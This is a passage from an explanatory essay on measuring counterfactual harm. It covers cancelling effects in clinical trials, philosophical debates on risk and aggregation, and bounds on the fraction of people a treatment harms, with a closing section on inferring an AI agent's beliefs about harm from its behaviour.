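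The same cancelling affects the number needed to treat, a statistic doctors use to explain trial results. The usual formula is 1/ATE, which gives 3.3 for both of Richens and colleagues' treatments, or ten patients treated for every three extra survivors. *Personalized Decision Making* criticizes indiscriminate use of this formula for treatments that may harm some people, and instead divides 1 by the probability of benefit. The result is still 3.3 for treatment 1 but falls to 2.5 for treatment 2. On its own, the lower number would make the more dangerous treatment look better, so a doctor would also need to know that treatment 2 harms one patient in ten. In Kallus's example, the usual formula gives an infinite number needed to treat, although one person in four benefits.

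### Cancelling within one person

A treatment's effect on one person can also be the net of a gain and a loss. Yan and colleagues separate a treatment's direct effect on health from its indirect effect through something else it changes, such as the level of toxicity in the body. They imagine two groups of equal size. The direct effect would turn a good outcome into a bad one in the first group and do the reverse in the second, but in both groups the indirect effect cancels it. Everyone ends up as they would have without treatment, so the fraction harmed is zero, even though each pathway, considered separately, harms half of the people.

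Richens and colleagues give a similar case. Alice steals money from Bob by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on Bob and gives him the same amount. Bob has lost nothing overall, but Alice's theft was surely harmful. Richens and colleagues therefore allow an analyst to leave out the pathway through Eve's decision and count only the direct loss.

Counterfactual harm therefore has a smaller version of the problem it is meant to solve, because somebody has to decide which effects to net against each other. It seems right to subtract the injury from the benefit when a rescuer breaks a man's leg while saving his life, but netting the effects seems wrong in Bob's case, perhaps because Alice deserves no credit for Eve's generosity.

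### Deaths that a drug prevents and deaths that it causes

In trials, cancelling is easiest to miss when benefit and harm affect the same outcome. If a treatment prevents some deaths and causes others, a comparison of death rates shows only the net difference. In a lung cancer trial that Yan and colleagues cite, by contrast, the researchers reported survival and adverse events separately, so readers can weigh one against the other. Adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival, and severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who received the combination and 65.8% of those who received chemotherapy with a placebo.

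Several common treatments help some patients and harm others. *Personalized evidence based medicine* gives the example of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, which can prevent strokes but can also cause them. Alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug given after a stroke, can also help or harm. *Controversies in Thrombolysis* describes a combined analysis of nine trials with 6,756 patients, which found that alteplase raises the risk of a fatal brain haemorrhage in the first few days but improves the overall odds of a good outcome if patients receive it within four and a half hours of the stroke.

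Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, has one of the largest benefits in cancer medicine. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) puts ten-year survival with the older chemotherapy drugs at about 10–20%. In the trial that established imatinib as standard care, 83.3% of the patients who started on it were alive after ten years, a gain of more than 60 percentage points.

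That gain comes from a comparison with earlier patients, not from randomisation. The trial's other group started on interferon and low-dose chemotherapy, but most switched to imatinib, after a median of nine months. This is probably why 78.8% of that group also survived ten years. The difference of 4.5 percentage points between the randomised groups mainly reflects whether patients started imatinib at once or somewhat later.

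Imatinib blocks an abnormal enzyme that the leukaemia cells need to survive. Some patients have mutations that stop the drug from binding to the enzyme, so it does little for them. In rare cases the drug itself causes liver failure and death, according to *Case Report of Acute Toxic Imatinib-induced Hepatitis*. A death from resistant leukaemia lowers the survival rate as much as a death from liver failure, so the difference in survival cannot show how many patients died of each cause.

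Suppose that 15% of patients would survive ten years without imatinib and 83% would with it. The difference of 68 points could mean that, of every 100 patients, the drug saved 68 and killed none who would otherwise have survived, or that it saved 70 and killed 2. Doctors have good reason to believe that the harm is small, but they base this on what they know about the drug and on monitoring patients' livers, not on the difference in survival. That evidence is also incomplete. The case report counts about 25 published reports of hepatitis caused by imatinib, but this count doesn't give a rate, because many cases may go unpublished.

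A count of survivors after ten years can also miss harm altogether. A patient who would have lived six years without imatinib might die of liver failure after four months on it. The drug shortens this patient's life by more than five and a half years but has no effect on ten-year survival, because the patient would be dead by then either way. Most patients used to die within ten years, so the count would probably miss the harm to most people whom the drug killed early in treatment.

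Knowing about the two causes lets doctors act on each. In the case report, a 56-year-old woman developed hepatitis after three months on imatinib, three days after her dose went up from 400 to 600 mg a day. Her doctors stopped the drug and gave her a steroid, and the hepatitis resolved within three months. The report recommends monitoring the liver during treatment. Researchers developed another drug, ponatinib, for patients with the T315I mutation, which makes the leukaemia highly resistant to imatinib.

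So even someone who cares only about the average has a reason to find out whom a treatment helps and whom it harms. A test for the allergy would let doctors withhold treatment 2 from the 20 patients in 100 whom it would kill. Ten of those 20 would survive untreated, so total survival would rise from 80% to 90%. No test could raise survival by identifying patients who should go without treatment 1, because that treatment leaves nobody worse off than they would be untreated.

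## Averaging over one person's chances and averaging over different people

Suppose a drug gives a patient a 99% chance of gaining a week of healthy life and a 1% chance of losing 90 weeks. The expected effect is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90 = +0.09 weeks, the same as the average for the 1,000 people in the last section, 990 of whom gained a week while ten lost 90 weeks each. The patient's figure averages two possible outcomes for one person, whereas the group's figure averages gains and losses that all happen, but to different people. The patient risks a loss for the sake of her own possible gain, while the ten people bear losses and the gains go to others.

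If nobody can tell beforehand who the ten are, each of the 1,000 people faces the single patient's gamble, so both descriptions are true. If a genetic test has identified the ten, the treatment's expected effect is −90 weeks for each of them and +1 week for everyone else. Treating all 1,000 people then does interventionist harm to the ten, provided the gene counts as one of their known features. Without the test, the treatment does no interventionist harm to anyone, although the same ten people lose the same 90 weeks. The average over all 1,000 people is +0.09 weeks either way, so anyone judging by that average would find no harm in either case.

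Measuring harm by expected outcomes assumes that giving people worse prospects harms them, whatever happens afterwards. When the average covers different people, it also assumes that gains to some can make up for losses to others. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

If the possible loss is 150 weeks instead of 90, the expected effect becomes 0.99 − 1.5 = −0.51 weeks. If nobody can identify the ten people who would lose 150 weeks, a doctor who gives the drug to all 1,000 people does interventionist harm to each of them, including the 990 who gain a week. This conclusion makes sense only if having a worse prospect is itself a harm.

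The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that a risk of harm is itself a harm. According to Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she starts from Joel Feinberg's view that to harm people is to set back their legitimate interests. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk lowers the victim's welfare. She also argues that, other things being equal, people want chances of benefit and don't want chances of injury. If thwarting a preference makes someone worse off, then exposing them to a chance of injury makes them worse off even if no injury follows. The risk has to be objective, meaning it depends on how often such actions lead to injury, not on what anyone believes.

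Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, holds that imposing a risk may be a wrong but cannot be a harm. According to *Lex Loci 2013* (2013), a student law journal, he argues that someone with full information about a deterministic world could sort all exposures to a risk into those that will injure and those that won't, and that only the exposures that will injure set back the victim's interest in health. In the drug example, if a gene determines who will lose 150 weeks, the other 990 people were never going to lose anything, and their "1% chance" reflects only ignorance of their genes. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if the law should compensate people solely for the injuries that result, which is the point in dispute.

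Courts have had to rule on this question. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) cites the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987) as the paradigm case. A hospital took five days to diagnose a 13-year-old boy's hip injury after a fall. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability, and awarded a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had more likely than not made the disability unavoidable. The trial judge in effect compensated the boy for a drop in his expected outcome, while the Lords asked what would have happened to him with proper care.

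Rowe agrees with Perry's conclusion and tests Finkelstein's view with a thought experiment. Beth connects a lottery machine with twenty balls to a gun aimed at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and knows nothing about it. The gun fires if the machine draws ball 13. Suppose it draws another ball. The risk could have harmed Adam only while the balls were tumbling, because there was no risk before Beth switched the machine on and none left once the ball came out. But suppose a perfect predictor knew all along that ball 13 would not come up. A guardian who knew the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk, although it would be rational to pay to remove a harm. Replying that real people lack the predictor's knowledge makes the risk a matter of belief, and a belief in Beth's head cannot set back Adam's interests. Rowe still thinks that Beth wrongs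 Adam.

The predictor can exist only if the draw is determined in advance. Rowe assumes, as Finkelstein does, that objective chances are compatible with determinism, but someone who thinks the draw is truly random could reject the example. Bowen objects, without relying on determinism, that people usually want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries. People who escape injury are therefore no worse off for having faced the risk, just as a skier who hopes for snow, gets it and then doesn't go skiing is no better off for the snow. Bowen allows that a risk might harm someone who hates being at risk for its own sake. But the harm would then depend on an unusual preference, whereas a negative expected-utility contrast counts as harm for everyone.

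Other defences of the idea that risk can be a harm cover fewer cases. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that a person who puts someone in danger in order to injure them damages the victim's dignity, whether or not an injury follows. This argument fits Beth better than it fits a doctor who misjudges a drug.

If Finkelstein is right, the drug with a possible loss of 150 weeks may well harm all 1,000 people as soon as they take it. But the ten also later lose 150 weeks each, and a definition based only on prospects omits this second harm. If Perry and Rowe are right, the drug harms only the ten, and the negative contrast is a forecast of harm and a good reason not to prescribe the drug. Rowe adds that treating objective risk as a harm would give people little guidance, since they usually can't know that risk. A doctor can calculate an expected-utility contrast, but only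 because it is based on what is known about the patient, so it is close to the kind of risk that, on Rowe's view, exists in the mind and cannot harm anyone.

### Treating many people like one person

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments in the 1950s for treating a distribution over many people like one person's gamble. In the first, you choose for the 1,000 people without knowing which of them you will be, with an equal chance of being each. If you maximise your own expected utility, you also maximise their average utility. Because ten of them lose 90 weeks, you have a 1% chance of losing 90 weeks. If your utility is weeks of healthy life, you should accept the drug, because its expected effect is +0.09 weeks.

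The second argument is a theorem about a planner who chooses for a group. It has three premises: each member ranks risky options by expected utility, the planner does the same, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A group of two shows why. Let W(a, b) be the value the planner places on an outcome that gives utility a to one member and b to the other, and consider two coin tosses:

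- In the first, heads gives (1, 0) and tails gives (0, 1).
- In the second, heads gives (1, 1) and tails gives (0, 0).

Both members have an expected utility of 0.5 in each toss, so both are indifferent, and the planner must be too:

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

If we set W(0, 0) = 0 on the planner's scale, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so the value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each. Giving everyone equal weight also requires assuming that one person's utility can be compared with another's and that everyone matters equally.

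The first toss always leaves one person better off than the other, and the second always leaves them equal. A planner who cares about equality might prefer the second, but Harsanyi's premises rule out that preference because neither person has a reason to prefer the second toss.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, because it balances gains and losses across a whole society the way one person might sensibly balance their own. A patient can accept a painful week for the sake of a healthier year, since the same person has both. When ten people lose 90 weeks so that 990 others can each gain one, the people who lose get none of the gains that are supposed to justify their loss. Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) applies the point to safety regulation. It contrasts maximising net benefit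 with a view that judges precautions by what people owe to one another.

A stricter version of the objection holds that adding up different people's suffering is meaningless. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody is suffering 2x. This is true, but someone who adds up harms can agree and still think that two toothaches are worse than one, because two people need relief. Rawls's objection is harder to answer. He denies that a trade is fair between people merely because one person would accept it for themselves. Harsanyi's first argument relies on that step, but his theorem doesn't, so anyone who rejects the theorem's conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

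### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory meant to respect the distinction between persons. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person affected, so one person's serious complaint outweighs any number of trivial ones. Contractualists must decide how to treat risk, because a complaint could be about a person's prospects before the action (*ex ante*) or about the outcome afterwards (*ex post*). Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015).

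Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves all of them but paralyses one leg in each child. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes. The table uses Rüger's scale, on which full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0.

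| Vaccine | Average over all children | Lowest expected utility of any child | Lowest outcome of any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0 (almost certain) |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0 | 0 |

The average does not distinguish vaccine 2 from vaccine 3. Someone who judges by outcomes prefers vaccine 1 to both of the others, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick judges by prospects and ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. He argues that if there were only one child, a doctor who cared about her would choose vaccine 2, which has an expected utility of 9.99 against 8 for vaccine 1, and that the same reasoning applies to each of the million children. Afterwards, the doctor could tell any child's parents that the choice was in that child's best interest. A doctor who chose vaccine 3 could not say this to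 the parents of the 1,000 children whom everyone knew it would fail.

The same distinction holds under interventionist harm if vaccine 1 is the default and doctors take the genes into account. Vaccine 2 then harms no one, because it raises every child's expected utility by 1.99. Vaccine 3 harms the 1,000 identified children by 8 points each, which an average over all million children would not show.

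The main objection is that Frick makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victims are. In Rüger's example, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, whose occupants would survive with disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that the villain should shoot at the others, since a loss of 10 is far worse than a loss of 0.5.

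Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. A shot at that box gives each of them an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62, and shots at the heavy boxes give 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52. By Frick's reasoning, the villain should now kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference, and thinks Frick has allowed the adding up across people that contractualism was meant to exclude. The result also depends on the number of hostages. With only 20, the figures would be 9.5 and 9.525, and the bystander should protect the person in the ordinary box, although no one's possible loss has changed.

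Frick accepts that numbers can matter in this way and calls this counting them "without aggregating", because each hostage would choose the same option out of self-interest. Rüger admits that the objection partly assumes what it sets out to show. But it does show that judging by prospects has a drawback, because learning a victim's name can then make a permissible action wrong. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail certain children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He argues that doctors may use it without running the test because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend. This argument would not excuse skipping a cheap test.

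Frick also concedes that his theory goes too far when one person's large risk is weighed against small risks to many others. It implies that a rescue team should save one trapped miner rather than spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about twenty lives, and Frick thinks that at some such number other moral principles must override his theory. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that in public health, too, saving the most people can conflict with saving those most at risk. John concludes that judging by prospects fits many of our intuitions about such cases, but perhaps not all.

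If vaccine 2 was in every child's interest, it is also hard to explain why the families of the children who die should be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of risky but useful practices. Interventionist harm doesn't explain it either, because by that measure vaccine 2 harmed nobody.

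### Adding up only the harms

One could avoid setting one person's gains against another's losses by adding up only the losses. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define the harm to a person as the amount by which the outcome's utility falls short of a default utility, or of the utility an alternative action would have given if that is lower. Harm is never negative, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. To introduce the problem of combining harms, they use the example of a vaccine to which some people react badly. Suppose the default is life without the vaccine, and the vaccine takes 90 weeks of healthy life from each of ten people and gives one week to each of 990 others. The total harm is then 900 weeks, which the 990 weeks gained do not reduce.

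Beckers and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximising expected utility favours killing him. If the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, they say, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This result depends heavily on the default, because if it were survival for all six, leaving Billy alone would harm five people and killing him would harm only one.

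Adding up harms still combines different people's losses, so it doesn't fully respect the distinction between persons. If a headache is a harm, enough headaches add up to more harm than a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that most people's judgements about such cases form a cycle. They think one death is worse than five million headaches. They think the headaches are worse than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people will risk driving to a pharmacy for painkillers. But they think exposing five million people to the same risk from a poisonous gas is worse than one death.

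Beckers and colleagues say there is no real cycle, because people treat the risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk from the gas. They propose weighting probabilities to reflect this. This is a plausible account of how people react, but it is awkward as a measure of harm, because the deaths on the road would not count even though each risk leads to five deaths on average. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider both how people judge risks and how they ought to judge them.

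They also want a measure of harm to reflect who suffers it. They note that we would feel quite differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 if those harmed all came from a poor minority than if they were picked at random. They therefore add a fixed penalty to the total whenever the average harm in some protected group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. The policymaker has to list these groups in advance, and the list could include every set of up to five people. An expanded version of the paper points out that the debate about harm in personalised medicine has considered only individual patients, although health policy usually affects groups.

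In the vaccine example, the penalty depends on whether anyone can identify the ten. If nobody can, each of the 1,000 people has an expected harm of 0.9 weeks, so every group has the same average and there is no penalty. Once a test identifies the ten, any five of them form a group with an average harm of 90 weeks, and the penalty applies if the set amount is less than 89.1 weeks. The total harm from vaccinating everyone is 900 weeks in both cases. But the test also lets doctors vaccinate only the other 990 people, which would reduce the harm to zero. In Rüger's case, every choice open to the bystander injures or kills someone.

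## What an average effect reveals about how many are harmed

Adding up harms, as Beckers and colleagues propose, requires some idea of how many people an action harms. A trial gives only averages, but these can still rule out some possibilities. If 95% of treated patients recover, the treatment can have prevented recovery in at most 5% of patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, this kind of reasoning gives exact limits on the fraction harmed.

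### One number a trial cannot fix

Let p₁ be the share of patients who would recover if everyone took a treatment, and p₀ the share who would recover if nobody did. A trial estimates both. Let h be the fraction harmed, meaning the share who would recover only without the treatment. Every patient belongs in one of four cells:

| | Recovers untreated | Does not recover untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
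| **Recovers treated** | p₀ − h | p₁ − p₀ + h | p₁ |
| **Does not recover treated** | h | 1 − p₁ − h | 1 − p₁ |
| **Total** | p₀ | 1 − p₀ | 1 |

The trial provides the table's totals. If h is known, the other three cells can be found by subtraction, so the table has only one free number, which the trial does not determine, however large it is.

No cell can be negative, and each cell therefore puts a condition on h:

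- The bottom left cell requires h ≥ 0.
- The top right cell requires h ≥ p₀ − p₁, which is minus the average treatment effect.
- The top left cell requires h ≤ p₀.
- The bottom right cell requires h ≤ 1 − p₁.

Together they give

max{0, −ATE} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

The upper limit exists because anyone the treatment harms must be among both those who would recover without it and those who would not recover with it.

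In Dawid and Senn's example, 49% of men would recover with the drug and 21% without it. The average effect is +0.28, so the lower limit on the share harmed is 0. The upper limit is 0.21, the smaller of the share who would recover without the drug (0.21) and the share who would not recover with it (0.51). The table shows three populations of 100 men that would all produce the same trial results. In the middle one, recovery with the drug and recovery without it are statistically independent.

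| | Fewest harmed | Independent | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 21 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 28 | 38.7 | 49 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 10.7 | 21 |
| Recovers neither way | 51 | 40.3 | 30 |

Dawid and Senn use a different free parameter, which equals the share of men the drug helps or harms. This share lies between 28% and 70%.

These limits use both recovery rates. If we knew only that the average effect was 28 percentage points, h could be as high as 0.36, because the share who benefit is h + 0.28 and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1.

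The distance between the limits is the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁. It is greatest when both recovery rates are 50%, as in Kallus's website test, where the limits are 0 and 50%. If one outcome is nearly certain, the limits are close together, so a trial of a treatment for mostly healthy people can narrow down how many it harms. For example, if 99% of people stay healthy without a preventive drug and 98% with it, the drug harms between 1% and 2% of them.

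*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) interprets the limits without counterfactuals, as limits on how much a doctor's strategy could improve on treating everybody. An ideal doctor would withhold the drug from exactly the patients it harms, which would raise the recovery rate by h. In Dawid and Senn's example, treating every man gives 49% recovery and h is at most 21%, so no way of selecting patients could achieve more than 49 + 21 = 70%. When the men choose for themselves, 70% recover, so the drug must harm 21% of them.

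### What knowledge of the treatment adds

Richens and colleagues' two treatments both raise survival from 50% to 80%. Given only a trial of either treatment, the share of all patients who die with it but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The lower limit is 0 because the average effect is positive, and the upper limit is the smaller of the 50% who survive untreated and the 20% who die treated.

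Treatment 1 is at the lower limit. Treatment 2 could be anywhere in the range, depending on how many of the patients with the fatal allergy would have survived untreated. Even perfect death certificates wouldn't reveal that number, because they would show only that the allergy killed 20 of every 100 patients.

Evidence that the two treatments differ in harm therefore has to come from knowledge of how they work. Statisticians use the term monotonicity for the assumption that a treatment makes nobody worse off. This assumption sets h to zero, and the biology supports it for treatment 1. Assuming monotonicity for a drug with poorly understood side effects would take for granted that the drug harms nobody, which is what researchers need to find out.

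*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* studies a weaker assumption for cases where outcomes involve real chance, so that two patients alike in every respect can fare differently. The paper proves that chance leaves the basic limits unchanged, because deterministic and chancy models can produce the same tables. Dawid and Senn's doubts about determinism therefore don't affect those limits, but chance does change what h means. In the paper's models, once everything that influences a patient is fixed, the treated and untreated outcomes are independent chance events. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a useless pill. The probability of recovering untreated but not treated is 0.5 × 0.5, so the pill "harms" 25% of patients and "benefits" another 25%. Most people would say that it does neither, and that this count mixes harm with bad luck. The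 paper suggests that decision-makers could use the figure for an ineffective treatment as a benchmark.

The weaker assumption is that treatment doesn't lower anyone's chance of recovery. A patient could then have a 40% chance without the drug and a 60% chance with it. Ordinary monotonicity would rule this out, because it requires at least one of the two outcomes to be certain. Under the weaker assumption, the share of patients harmed, h, is at most (1 − ATE)/4. For an ATE of 0.28, this is 18%, half of the 36% that the ATE alone allows.

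### Limits within groups

Trials usually record features such as age and sex, and these can narrow the limits. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the recovery rates among people with features x. Kallus proves that

E[max{0, p₀(X) − p₁(X)}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X)}]

One works out both limits for each kind of person, then averages each limit across the kinds, weighting each kind by its share of the population. The table shows this for an invented treatment in a population that is half younger people and half older people.

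| | Recovery untreated | Recovery treated | Average effect | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 90% | +40 points | 0% | 10% |
| Older | 30% | 10% | −20 points | 20% | 30% |
| **Everyone, ignoring age** | **40%** | **50%** | **+10 points** | **0%** | **40%** |
| **Everyone, using age** | **40%** | **50%** | **+10 points** | **10%** | **20%** |

The data are consistent with the treatment harming no one if we leave out people's ages, but including the ages shows that it harms at least one person in ten and at most one in five.

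Kallus's limits are *sharp*, which means that nobody could narrow them without more data or assumptions. He proves this by constructing, for each kind of person, two populations that both match the data. Recoveries with and without treatment overlap as much as possible in the first population and as little as possible in the second. The first gives the lower limit, the second gives the upper limit, and mixtures of the two give every value in between.

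He also gives the exact condition under which the fraction harmed is identified. The distance between the limits is the average, over all kinds of people, of the smallest of the four rates p₀(x), 1 − p₀(x), p₁(x) and 1 − p₁(x). None of these can be negative, so the average is zero only if the smallest rate is zero for practically every kind of person. The features must therefore predict with certainty what would happen under at least one of the two options. That option can differ between groups. For example, the fraction harmed would be identified if some people were sure to recover untreated and all the others were sure not to recover with treatment. Dawid and Senn derive the same condition and call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

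In a simulation by Kallus, the limits on the fraction harmed are 0 and 50% when the features predict nothing, and they converge on 25% as the features come closer to determining both outcomes. The simulation has no true fraction harmed to compare the limits with, because Kallus specified only the recovery rates, which are consistent with every value between the limits.

### What the lower limit detects

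A group adds to the lower limit only if the treatment hurts its members on average. It then adds its average loss, weighted by its share of the population. When recovery counts as 1 and failure as 0, that average loss is the interventionist harm of treating a member of the group, so the lower limit is the weighted sum of interventionist harm across groups. In the example, older people lose 20 points and make up half the population, which gives 10%.

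Trial data can prove that a treatment harms somebody only if its average effect is negative in some recorded group, which is also when the treatment does interventionist harm. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* credits Sarvet and Stensrud with a similar result, that the two rival measures detect harm in the same cases. This supports using interventionist harm as a test for provable harm, but a treatment can pass the test and still harm people, as treatment 2 does.

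The lower limit is also the number of extra recoveries that doctors could achieve by using the features to decide whom to treat. In the example, treating everyone gives 50% recovery. Treating only the younger people gives (90 + 30)/2 = 60%, and the gain of 10 points equals the lower limit. Compared with treating nobody, this policy harms between 0 and 5% of the population, so the data no longer prove any harm. The upper limit is 5% because only the younger half receives treatment and at most 10% of them are harmed by it.

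Kallus proves that, in general, if every group gets the option with the better average, the data can never rule out that everyone is getting the option that is better for them. The data usually can't establish this either. In the example, up to 10% of people might do badly under the policy but would have done well under the opposite choice.

### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied his limits to a large controlled experiment in France, which Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand reported in 2014. The experiment compared three kinds of help for unemployed people: standard benefits, counselling from a public provider and counselling from a private one. Kallus counted an outcome as good if the person had a job within six months.

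Suppose a policymaker is considering replacing private counselling with public counselling. The average effect of the change is slightly positive, so the policymaker might go ahead, especially if it also saved money. If people's characteristics are ignored, the lower limit on the fraction harmed is zero, which gives no reason to object. When Kallus used the characteristics recorded before the programmes began, the lower limit and the bottom of its confidence interval both rose above zero. Some people who would have found work within six months with private counselling would therefore not have done so with public counselling. He found the same for a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

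An analyst who searches many groups for losses will find some by chance. Kallus guarded against this by splitting the data. He used one part to estimate which kinds of people a change hurts on average and another to measure the loss among them, then rotated the parts. If the estimates pick out the wrong people, the measured loss includes some who gain on average or leaves out some who lose. Either error makes the lower limit too low, so in a large sample such mistakes shouldn't make a change look more harmful than it is.

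The finding is still modest, since Kallus claims only that there is some harm and calls the recorded characteristics "somewhat uninformative". The analysis also can't identify who was harmed, because a group that loses on average may include many who gain. And because of the six-month cut-off, somebody who finds work in the seventh month instead of the fifth counts as harmed, while somebody who searches for two years instead of one does not.

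### Outcomes with more than two values

For outcomes such as income or years of life, the lower limit on the share of people harmed comes from comparing the treated and untreated groups at every threshold. If 40% of treated people and 30% of untreated people live less than five years, the treatment must shorten the lives of at least 10%. The lower limit is the largest such excess at any threshold.

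In a large population with the same outcomes as the six patients in the first table, the share of people below any given threshold is no larger with treatment than without it, so the lower limit on the share harmed is zero. The upper limit is one half, because no way of pairing the treated outcomes with the untreated ones leaves more than three of the six worse off with treatment. The true share is one third. Here, knowing the patients' ages changes neither limit.

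The limits can be even wider with real data. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates the effect of requiring pawnshop borrowers to repay on a fixed structure. The share who would pay more has a lower limit of 2% to 6% and an upper limit of 69% to 75% (95% confidence intervals), so the rule could harm a few borrowers or most of them. But the central estimate of the upper limit is 72%, so at least 28% would save money, more than twice the share who want such a contract.

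### Harm along separate paths

Yan and colleagues calculate separate limits on the fractions of patients a treatment harms directly and indirectly. If the indirect path is toxicity, a drug directly harms a patient who would be worse off on it even if toxicity stayed at its untreated level. It indirectly harms a patient whom the change in toxicity itself makes worse off. Gains and losses can cancel within one person, so the two fractions need not add up to the total fraction harmed.

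Yan and colleagues simulated 300 groups of 5,000 people, with a treatment that improved the average outcome. Overall, the treatment harmed 22% of people. Its direct effect harmed 41%, and its indirect effect harmed 22%. The table gives the limits that an analyst who knew the relevant distributions perfectly would obtain in the simplest version.

| | True fraction harmed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
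|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 22% | 8% | 33% |
| Direct | 41% | 22% | 45% |
| Indirect | 22% | 18% | 80% |

The ranges that their method estimated from the simulated data were somewhat wider on average, so its errors were mostly on the cautious side.

Yan and colleagues then turned to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier analyses had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. They separated the offer's effect through neighbourhood poverty from its effects by other routes, and estimate that those other routes harmed the mental health of at least 27% of adults. Their limits on the share harmed through neighbourhood poverty were too wide to be very useful.

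The experimenters assigned the vouchers by lot, but families chose where to live. The 27% figure therefore also depends on the assumption that, among families with the same recorded features and the same result in the draw, neighbourhood poverty is unrelated to any other influence on mental health. Depression may make it harder for a parent to move to a better area, in which case the assumption fails. The figure also does not mean that 27% were worse off overall, since a better neighbourhood may have made up for the direct harm.

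Knowing the intermediate steps can also narrow the limits on total harm. Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, consider two treatments, each of which puts a patient in one of three health states with equal probability. Everyone then receives the same care, and half the patients in each state do badly. Based on the final outcomes alone, switching treatments could harm up to 50% of patients.

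Suppose that the treatment matters only through the health state, and that chance at the second stage is independent of chance at the first. For any patient, at most one of the three states leads to a different result from the other two. The choice of treatment can change the patient's result only if exactly one of the treatments leads to that state. Each treatment leads there a third of the time, so the choice matters for at most two-thirds of patients. Since both treatments have the same success rate, half of those patients lose by the switch and half gain, so the upper limit on the share harmed falls to one third.

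Two patient simulators could therefore match on every health state and outcome rate, even if the switch harmed no one in the first and a third of patients in the second. The improvement in the upper limit also depends on the assumptions. If the same hidden frailty affected both stages, the limit would rise, and with enough dependence between the stages it would return to one half. When Qi and Xiong tested public clinical simulators, their method gave no narrower limits than a simpler one that compares the states two at a time.

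### What an agent believes about harm

The same arithmetic applies when the unknown table is inside an AI system. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about the harm an agent expects its actions to do. They treat the agent as if it had an internal model of the world, and define its beliefs as the probabilities that follow from this model. The observer sees what the agent does and what happens next. The key assumption, called grounding, is that the agent's model correctly predicts the results of each action.

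Grounding gives the observer the totals of the agent's table but not its individual cells. Suppose a medical agent recommends a treatment with 80% survival to patients of whom 50% would survive without it. The observer can conclude only that the agent expects between 0 and 20% of all patients to die with the treatment who would have lived without it. An agent that expected 0% and one that expected 20% would make the same recommendation if both aimed only to maximise survival.

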